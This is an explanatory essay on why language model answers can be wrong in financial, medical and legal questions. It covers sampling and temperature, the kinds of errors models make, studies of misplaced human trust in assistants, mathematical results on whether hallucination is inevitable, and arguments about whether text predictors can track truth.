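# The reliability of language model answers in high-stakes domains, and the limits of self-checking

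## How language models produce answers, and what makes an answer reliable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. These models run ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, which people now ask about their money, health and legal position. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, with most messages asking for information or practical guidance. In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports on a Gallup study in which 18% of the American adults who had looked for financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools.

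Much of what language models produce is correct, but some of it is false, and the false parts read much like the rest. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, only one in five said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. Judging an answer requires some idea of how the model produced it.

### From predicted words to an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

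Language models also answer questions by predicting the next word. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles", the most likely next word is "Darwin". Each prediction depends on the words already produced, so a wrong first word can lead to a wrong sentence.

The program could always take the likeliest word, a method known as greedy decoding. Identical input would then yield identical output every time, but the prose tends to come out generic and repetitive, so most systems draw the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The network first computes a raw score *u* for each word, and the temperature τ enters when the program turns scores into probabilities:

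probability of word *i* = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ)

In the four-word example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. At τ = 0.1 the probability is 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding, and at τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A lower temperature would probably have made the answers more consistent, but it would not have made them correct, because it only favours the words that already had the highest scores.

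### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and most of what the weights encode comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and at each position compare its prediction with the word that comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so if "all" had a probability of 0.44, the penalty would be about 0.82, and if it had 0.95, about 0.05. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. This teaches the model a great deal, because predicting the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" takes some arithmetic, and completing a sentence on who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes some literary history.

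Raschka points out in *Next token prediction* that next-word training supplies no direct labels for factual correctness, so a false sentence in the corpus affects the model's weights just as a true one does. Some kinds of error still fade with more training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows consistent patterns, with a pet's birthday, which can't be predicted from any number of other pets' birthdays. Much of personal finance is also hard to predict from patterns. Thousands of pages repeat how compound interest works, but the annual fee on one small fund may appear on a single page or on none.

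Pretraining a model to predict the next word is only one of several steps in building a chatbot, though explanations for lay readers often stop there, as CSET's *The surprising power of next word prediction* notes. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they use pairs of responses in which people have usually marked one as accepted and the other as rejected, and they reward the model for producing the accepted kind. Developers of reasoning models also train the model to write out its working at length before it answers.

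One aim of this stage is to reduce false statements, according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026). Preference labels are an imperfect tool for this because they record which response somebody liked better, and a person who cannot check a claim may well prefer the false one.

### Recalling a fact and reading it

A fact in a model's answer can come from the model's weights, if it absorbed the fact during training, or from its context, the text available to it when it answers: the user's question, any document supplied with it, and the reply so far. *RoDeL* (2026), a paper on converting documents from one form to the other, explains that text in the context takes up room every time it is used, while knowledge in the weights persists and takes up none. Reading a document doesn't change the weights, so the model does not carry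 its contents into the next conversation unless someone supplies them again.

Suppose someone asks for this year's limit on contributions to a retirement account. Without a document, the model reconstructs a figure from training text that may be years old. If the tax authority's current page is in the context, the model only has to copy the number. Reading from a supplied source is therefore better for facts that change, but it isn't fully reliable. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training. *KScope* (2025) tested nine models on four sets of questions. Supporting text raised the share of consistently correct answers on all four, but by very different amounts, and in some cases it led to what looked like random guessing.

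### Four kinds of wrong answer

Ground truth means the facts against which someone judges an answer, independent of what the model or its training text says. If a thousand web pages repeat last year's tax threshold, the ground truth is still the threshold now in force. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Usage varies, and the MIT notes apply the word to any false information a model outputs. An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for missing information.

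The most obvious way a language model can fail is by making up a fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Claude gave the name of a closed-end fund (a pooled investment with a fixed number of shares) and described it as trading on the New York Stock Exchange. ChatGPT gave a statistical term, and DeepSeek gave a kind of group purchase. All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked where the letters came from.

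Because outdated facts were once true, they are harder to catch than inventions such as a nonexistent fund. If a model gives the retirement contribution limit from two years ago, a user who searches for the figure may find old pages that confirm it.

In a faulty calculation, the inputs are right but the result is wrong. A deposit of $10,000 at 5% a year, compounded annually, grows to about $16,289 in ten years; an answer of $15,000 includes $500 of interest for each year but omits the interest on earlier interest. Models make such errors even on small tasks. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The researchers attribute counting errors to a poor internal representation of the problem. This cause differs from the one behind the birthday errors, because no fact was missing from the model's training.

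The last kind is a sound general answer that does not fit the person asking. Advice to put spare cash into a retirement account suits a saver with a steady income and an emergency fund, but it could seriously harm someone with card debt at 25% interest and rent due on Friday. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user's circumstances affect the safety of a reply. They drew up questions on health and money from Reddit posts, collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had professionals in the two fields write profiles of people in more and less vulnerable circumstances. Another model then rated the safety of each reply on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular profile.

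The replies scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, but the same replies scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Adding up to five personal details to the question did not close the gap, even when professionals had picked the details they thought mattered most. The exact scores may be unreliable, because the judge was itself a language model and the team did not formally validate its ratings against human ones. However, scores were lower for highly vulnerable users across all three models and both subjects.

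A model hallucinates when it presents an invented fund, an outdated limit or a wrong sum as fact. Advice can be unsuitable even if every statement in it is true, in which case it will pass a test that compares its statements with ground truth.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It treats wrong answers and withheld answers the same, though the difference matters a great deal to the person asking. OpenAI gave an example in 2025 with two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, with 24% of its answers correct against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, counting all questions asked. But o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while the newer model was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Someone who acted on every answer would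 have been misled nearly three times as often by o4-mini. A separate measure, the hallucination rate, accounts for this difference. It is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that a model either answered wrongly or abstained on.

Wrong answers matter largely because users usually cannot spot them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) observes that hallucinated output often matches correct output in tone and fluency, so a non-expert has little basis for telling them apart.

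Jones and colleagues tested people's judgement directly by having participants answer 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular option. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They sided 67% of the time with an assistant that was always right and 21% of the time with one that was always wrong. Among participants who got no such feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. The researchers had picked hard questions, on which a separate group of students scored 47%, about the same as guessing. The results therefore apply to people who know little about the subject, as is true of many people who ask for advice.

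Expertise partly protects people from a model's wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined cases in which physicians had the right answer unaided and then saw a wrong one from a model. The physicians kept their own answer about 65% of the time, though there were few such cases and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%. They kept it only 35% of the time when they judged that at least one cited source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 92% when none did.

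A reliable system is right when it answers and abstains when it is likely to be wrong. Knowing when to abstain depends on calibration, which is how closely the system's confidence matches its accuracy.

### What makes a domain high-stakes

How reliable an answer needs to be depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. The harm from getting the same fact wrong can also vary with the setting. The MIT notes by Kalai and colleagues give the example of a birthday, which is harmless to get wrong in casual conversation but dangerous in a hospital that uses it to confirm a patient's treatment.

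In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002) call a decision high-stakes when it carries a large possible financial or emotional loss and is expensive to reverse. Their examples include choosing a medical therapy and choosing an investment policy. Legal decisions often qualify too. For example, missing a filing deadline can permanently end a claim.

In high-stakes domains, people who ask a machine for advice also have trouble detecting its errors. Kunreuther and colleagues describe feedback on high-stakes choices as sparse, and people misread what little they get. In one earthquake simulation they cite, participants could pay to protect a building. When the protection was useless, they took the continuing damage as a sign that they had spent too little, and when it worked, they concluded that earthquakes were not very harmful. A saver who picks the wrong pension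 fund at 30 may not find out until 65, if at all, and a patient who recovers cannot tell whether the advice helped. Feedback was also missing for the participants who, about half the time, followed an assistant that was always wrong.

### Remedies, and the evidence about them

Three methods are commonly used, in research and in everyday use, to try to make answers more reliable. Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times and treating agreement among the answers as a sign that they are right. Self-checking means asking the model to judge or revise its own answer. Retrieval means searching for documents and having the model answer from them rather than from what it learned in training.

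Different kinds of evidence about these remedies, and about the errors they are meant to catch, support different conclusions. A mathematical proof can show that errors must occur, but only under its stated assumptions, so a theorem about pretrained models does not settle what post-training can repair. Measurements of a model's internal activity can show whether that activity contains information about a statement's truth that the written answer does not reflect. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, allow comparisons between releases, though Kempermann and colleagues caution that benchmark scores often fail to predict performance in deployment.

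Controlled experiments can identify causes because they vary one thing at a time, such as whether people receive feedback, but they usually use tidier questions than people ask in real life. Tests of deployed chatbots use the same products as the public, including any search tools and hidden instructions the company has added, but the company can change its product the week after the test. To see what happens to people who act on the answers, researchers need simulations of their decisions, trials with human participants, or records such as court rulings. These records are biased because they include only errors that somebody noticed.

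## Mathematical results on why text prediction produces errors

Theory best explains errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as DeepSeek-V3's three wrong guesses at Kalai's birthday. Several groups of researchers have proved theorems about how often a text predictor gets such facts wrong and whether better training could eliminate these errors. They disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable, largely because they set different requirements for the model.

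### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied how often a pretrained model would invent facts if its training text contained no errors. Their theorem covers only what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody could deduce without having read them. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. The theorem excludes systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which anyone who knows the rule can work out without having seen that pair of numbers before.

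The result rests on the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from 1953 for judging how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, counting repeats, and 200 of them appear only once. The method estimates that 200/1,000, or 20%, of new statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. This works because a statement removed at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of having no copy among the other 999, and a new statement is in much the same position as the removed one.

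Kalai and Vempala then assume that the model is calibrated, in a sense they define for text generation. Among statements that the model produces with about the same probability, the average frequency in real text must match that probability. In the example, 20% of real statements give birthdays that are absent from the training text, so about 20% of a calibrated model's output must also give birthdays that are absent from it. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model cannot distinguish true dates from false ones, and each person has 364 false dates and one true one. A model that only repeated its training text would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give zero probability to a fifth of what people write.

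In its simplest form, the theorem holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Here the hallucination rate is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, unlike the measure that counts only questions a model failed to answer correctly. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents *n*. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods far outnumber facts and the training set is large. Kalai and Vempala also describe a crude but almost perfectly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate, so nobody can prove a much higher lower bound that holds in general.

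The proof relies on strong assumptions: each document contains at most one fact, the world does not change, and after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The last assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit. A weaker version of the theorem relaxes this assumption. Because the theorem assumes an unchanging world, it does not cover errors from outdated facts, such as last year's tax threshold, which occur in addition to the errors it predicts.

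### From recognising errors to making them

Kalai and Vempala's main theorem left out the user's question and the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues included both in their 2026 paper and reached the result by a more general argument, which starts from the premise that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones, and its error rate in recognising valid statements sets a lower bound on its error rate in producing them.

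The recognition task, called "is-it-valid", is to label each statement in a test as valid or as an error. Half the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible false statements picked at random.

A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. The researchers turn the probabilities into labels with a cut-off at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a higher probability than that, and as an error otherwise. The theorem then states:

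err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements in the is-it-valid test that get the wrong label.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all the plausible ones.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off with the share of the training distribution that those statements make up.

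The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. Above it, the only labelling mistakes are false statements labelled valid. The test picks each of these with probability 1/(2|E|), while the model generates each with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. The model's errors above the cut-off are therefore at least double its labelling mistakes there.

Below the cut-off, the mistakes are valid statements to which the model gave too little probability. Suppose they make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. If δ is small, about 30% of the model's own output also falls below the cut-off. Very little of that can be valid statements, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false statements.

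The argument depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes it so. Suppose the statements above the cut-off make up 70% of the training distribution but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Scaling their probabilities up, and the others down to compensate, would reduce the average penalty that pretraining is designed to minimise. Training should therefore make that adjustment if the model is flexible enough. A small δ is also a modest requirement, since even a model that had learned nothing and gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

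### A worked example with birthdays

When there are questions, the ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.0055. Take err_iiv to be 0.15 and δ to be 0.01, figures chosen purely for illustration:

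err ≥ 2 × 0.15 − 0.0055 − 0.01 ≈ 0.28

The model will give a wrong date at least 28% of the time. Its err_iiv would be 0.15 if the training text lacked the birthdays of 30% of the people in the questions and the model spread its guesses for them evenly over the year. By direct calculation, it would then be wrong in 364 out of 365 such cases, or 29.9% of all questions, which is close to the 28% minimum.

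In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues point out that the bound applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, including methods that don't write one word at a time. A model starting a sentence it cannot truthfully finish is therefore not a full explanation for hallucination. Cleaning up the training text and adding many honest "I don't know" answers doesn't remove the bound, because the theorem already allows for both.

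### The singleton rate

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result in terms of what they call the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an actual answer, divided by the total number of training examples, *N*. With probability of at least 99%, any training method yields a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

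where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They also prove that an efficient method exists which produces a calibrated model with an error rate of no more than sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√*N*, where |E| is this time the largest number of wrong answers. Their example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That rounds off the small terms. With a billion training examples and δ = 0, the formulas put the lowest achievable error rate between about 19% and 20%. With a million examples the guaranteed floor falls to about 8%, so the theorem has force only for large training sets.

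The singleton rate is a rough guide to which facts a model is more likely to get wrong. Models seldom get national capitals wrong, and the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero because every capital appears many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect high rates for details from obituaries and the minutes of town meetings. In personal finance, the annual fee on a small fund might also have a high rate. A bigger training set does not necessarily solve the problem, because Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once however large the collection grows.

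### Experiments on the singleton relation

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the main experimental test of this relation. They began with bigram models, which choose each word by looking only at the one before. The training data were 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. As the rate increased, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

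That slope is half what it would be if the hallucination rate equalled the monofact rate. The result is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. But it means that the monofact rate alone is not enough to determine a model's error rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied a good deal with the kind of model, its size and the data, and they claim only that the three quantities move together as the theory predicts.

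The researchers then fine-tuned four small transformers (the type of network behind current chatbots) on invented biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also deliberately worsened calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of the smallest model, T5-small, which made it overconfident about those examples. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy at completing prompts stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition early in training cut it by 8–10%. Miscalibration makes it possible for a model's hallucination rate to fall below the monofact rate, but does not ensure it.

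*Innovation (2026)* reports a related pattern in another set of simple word-sequence models. A model's "innovation" rate, roughly how often it produces statements absent from its training data, closely tracked its hallucination rate according to each of five judges. This held even though the setting broke a core assumption of Kalai and Vempala's theory.

Kalai and colleagues write that Miao and Kearns's work "largely corroborates" the theory. The results do support it, but they come from small models and artificial data. The support is also less independent than it appears, because the paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

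### Poor models and invented references

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because the model was poorly suited to the task, not because of singletons. The same theorem covers this case. If even the best model of a given type mislabels many statements in the is-it-valid test, every model of that type must also generate many errors.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of" in both cases. Its prediction is therefore the same for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it has trained on.

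The model miscounts the letters in "DEEPSEEK" because it receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counts letters reliably because it first spells the word out. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

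The theory has more trouble explaining made-up references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Most publications should not be singletons, because authors list their papers on websites and CVs, publishers advertise them, and indexes copy the details. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason that a pretrained model must invent references. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store every title, and the 2026 paper likewise points to poor models. Neither paper tests this explanation. The bounds are lower limits on the error rate, so extra errors do not contradict them, but the singleton rate clearly misses an important source of hallucination. A model may misstate even a fact that appears on dozens of pages, such as the fee on a popular fund.

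### Impossibility arguments from computability

A second family of results holds regardless of how often facts appear in the training data. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any failure of a model to reproduce the output of a "ground truth function", which assigns one correct answer to every possible input. The paper proves that every model fails to reproduce at least one such function.

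The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. It starts with an ordered list of all the models in some broad class and an ordered list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

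Xu and colleagues derive the corollary that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating, whatever prompts it receives. This rules out only the complete elimination of hallucinations across all conceivable ground truths, so it is consistent with a self-check that removes 99% of a model's errors.

Later papers repeat the argument in stronger language. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* describes hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional" on the grounds that it occurs on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary (2025)* gives the example of a paradox in which a user asks a model for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence it produces is wrong, and a refusal does not complete the task.

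The step from these constructions to real questions is weak. The proof defines its ground truth so that it differs from the models' answers, and nothing suggests that contribution limits or drug doses behave like that. Xu and colleagues reason that because their formal world is part of the real one, hallucination must be inevitable in the real one too. This shows at most that any given model will get some question wrong.

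Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this objection precise. An infinite set of questions can still have a very small probability of coming up. A model that failed on every question longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many, and no user would ever notice. Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument but prove that the probability of hallucination can still come arbitrarily close to zero, given a suitable training method and enough good training data. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than the limit established by the diagonal argument.

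Their own guarantee is also far from practice, because it depends on having enough data. Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers cases where the data are insufficient, such as facts that appear once or never, so it is more relevant to somebody asking a chatbot about an obscure fund.

### The trade-off between validity and breadth

A third group of theorems concerns whether a model can avoid errors and still produce the full range of valid statements. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models this as a game. An adversary secretly chooses a "language", meaning a set of valid strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a new string that belongs to the language, without feedback on whether it succeeded.

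Work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin, dating back to 1967, showed that an algorithm in this setting usually cannot identify which language the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can still generate valid new strings in that language. For any countable list of candidate languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes and produces only valid new strings after that.

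The algorithm succeeds by generating conservatively. *On Characterizations for Language Generation (2024)* explains that it keeps a sequence of candidate languages that fit everything seen so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from one far along the sequence. The true language eventually appears in the sequence, and every later candidate is a subset of it, so it contains only valid strings. Suppose the valid strings are the multiples of 4 and the adversary has revealed 8, 16 and 24. An algorithm that generates even numbers may produce 10, which is an error, while one that generates only multiples of 8 will make no errors but will never produce valid strings such as 12.

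*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that this loss of range is usually unavoidable. A model has breadth if, with enough training data, it can produce every valid string it has not yet seen. For most collections of candidate languages, no model in a large class that includes next-word predictors can have breadth and also avoid errors. Achieving both becomes possible if the training data include negative examples (strings labelled as invalid). Post-training can supply such labels, and Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that this feedback may be crucial for reducing hallucination without narrowing what a model can produce.

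However, accepting some errors does not always allow more breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation (2026)* measures breadth as a density, roughly the proportion of valid strings that an algorithm covers. For any positive hallucination rate and any density up to one half, the paper constructs a collection of languages for which that rate is the lowest possible, however little the algorithm covers, and that density is the highest possible, however much it hallucinates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee covers every countable list, so these collections must be uncountable, and it is unclear what they would correspond to in ordinary language.

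All of this work is only loosely connected to factual questions. A model that lacks breadth in the formal sense may only fail to produce some rare but valid sentences, which a person asking about a mortgage would not need. The loss matters if the model also stops answering questions it could have answered correctly.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, despite the title of their paper. Their theorem applies to a model that imitates its training text well, and developers can change that behaviour afterwards. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a deliberately simple counterexample, a program that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, so it can add 3 and 8 or give the chemical symbol for gold, and it responds to everything else with "I don't know".

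Such a program does not violate the bound, because its δ is large. In the birthday example, a model that answered "I don't know" for the 30% of people it had never read about would make no errors, and its δ would be 0.30. The large δ means only that the model's output no longer resembles its training text, in which people rarely write "I don't know" after someone's name. The model's confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly. This account is at least consistent with OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

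Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for individual models does not apply when a model can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine. Looking a fact up also weakens the singleton argument, since the model no longer has to guess a figure that appears on only one web page once that page is in its context. But according to the preprint, search may fail to find the answer, in which case the model can still guess, and it may not help with miscalculations.

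The two sides therefore disagree more about what a model has to do than about the mathematics. Errors are certain if it must answer every conceivable question, but none of these theorems rules out a model that can abstain or look things up and is almost always right when it answers, although it might have to abstain often. Financial, medical and legal advice is closer to the second case, because people making important decisions can usually take an unanswered question elsewhere.

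Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Three of the four researchers are current or former employees of OpenAI, which has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check the proofs. The theorems support only part of the conclusion. They show that pretraining creates pressure towards errors and that a system can in principle escape that pressure, but they do not explain why chatbots keep guessing after post-training that aims to stop them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks that reward a lucky guess over "I don't know", an explanation that depends on how developers test and select their models.

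## Whether a text predictor can track the truth: arguments and measurements inside models

A model can abstain to avoid the errors that pretraining encourages, but to abstain at the right times it needs an internal signal of how likely it is to be right. Some linguists and philosophers doubt that a program trained to predict text could have such a signal. Others reply that good prediction requires one, and researchers have begun to look for it in models' internal activity.

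### Form without meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. It defines form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what people use it to convey about things outside language, such as a window or a bank account. Training text contains only form, so the paper concludes that a system cannot learn meaning from any amount of it.

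They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. The octopus manages small talk. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply followed similar messages in the past. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

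The story has proved a poor forecast of what language models would be able to do. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. However, the argument covers only systems trained purely on predicting text. Bender and Koller accept that photographs, labelled examples or software tests that pair a program with its expected output could supply some meaning, so a chatbot that has had post-training is at least partly outside their argument. They also grant that text-only models learn "some reflection of meaning", and their argument sets no limit on how useful that reflection can be.

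The argument is also about meaning, which is different from truth. Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing what a speaker means to convey with the facts, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. A program that understands nothing might still separate true sentences from false ones, much as a spelling checker finds errors in words it does not understand.

### Indifference to truth

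A second sceptical argument is that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Some philosophers say this holds whether or not the program has intentions. Without intentions, it cannot intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from its design, which aims at text that reads as if a person wrote it. These philosophers object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model normally perceives the facts and occasionally misperceives them, whereas true and false answers come from the same process.

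Those who call language models bullshitters are right about how the models produce text, and right that the pretraining penalty depends on the next word and not on the truth. But their argument is little help in predicting how often a model will be wrong. They concede that true sentences may be more likely continuations, provided people write truths more often than chance, and reply that a bullshitter can be accurate too. A model's training objective also doesn't settle what its internal workings respond to.

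In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) argues that a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. Fisher argues that models can do this, but need not if they have appropriate guardrails. Whether a given model does depends on what happens inside it before it answers, which researchers could check.

### Why prediction can reward tracking facts

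In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that both kinds of sceptic confuse a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs accurate beliefs about companies to earn it. Similarly, a model that only predicts words might predict them better by representing facts, because much of its training text was written by people who were trying to get facts right. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that models cannot represent the world because they only predict words, and the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

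This reply shows that a text predictor could track the truth, not that any existing model does. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that in some settings accurate beliefs give little or no advantage, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way that learning to predict text could lead a model to distinguish true statements from false ones. They propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If a page has called the moon landing a hoax, a model that represents that claim as false can give a higher probability to "flat" when the page describes the shape of the Earth.

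In their artificial version, each training example states two facts, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality. With probability ρ (rho), both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised all the correct facts can use the first statement to judge whether to expect a correct second one. If there are very many possible random values, this lowers its average penalty on the second fact by

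saving = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The saving is greatest, about 0.69, when half the examples are correct (ρ = 0.5). It falls to 0.50 when 80% are correct and to only 0.06 when 99% are. Even at 99%, small networks trained on this data first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, developed an internal separation between true and false statements.

Ravfogel and colleagues saw how the separation worked in a simplified version of the network. The network compares the value it has stored for a subject with the value it has just read. If they match, the two signals largely cancel. A later step rescales what remains to a fixed size, which strengthens the prediction of the next fact. The network therefore becomes more confident after a true statement and less confident after a false one.

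The evidence that real text has this pattern is thinner. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2% of the described events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. But this measures only indirectly whether falsehoods cluster, because the labels concern whether an event happened according to the article. A correct report that a merger fell through would count as "false".

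"Truth" in the artificial data also has a narrow sense, because the correct value for each subject is the one that appears most often. A network of this kind would treat last year's tax threshold as true if most of its training text still gave that figure.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

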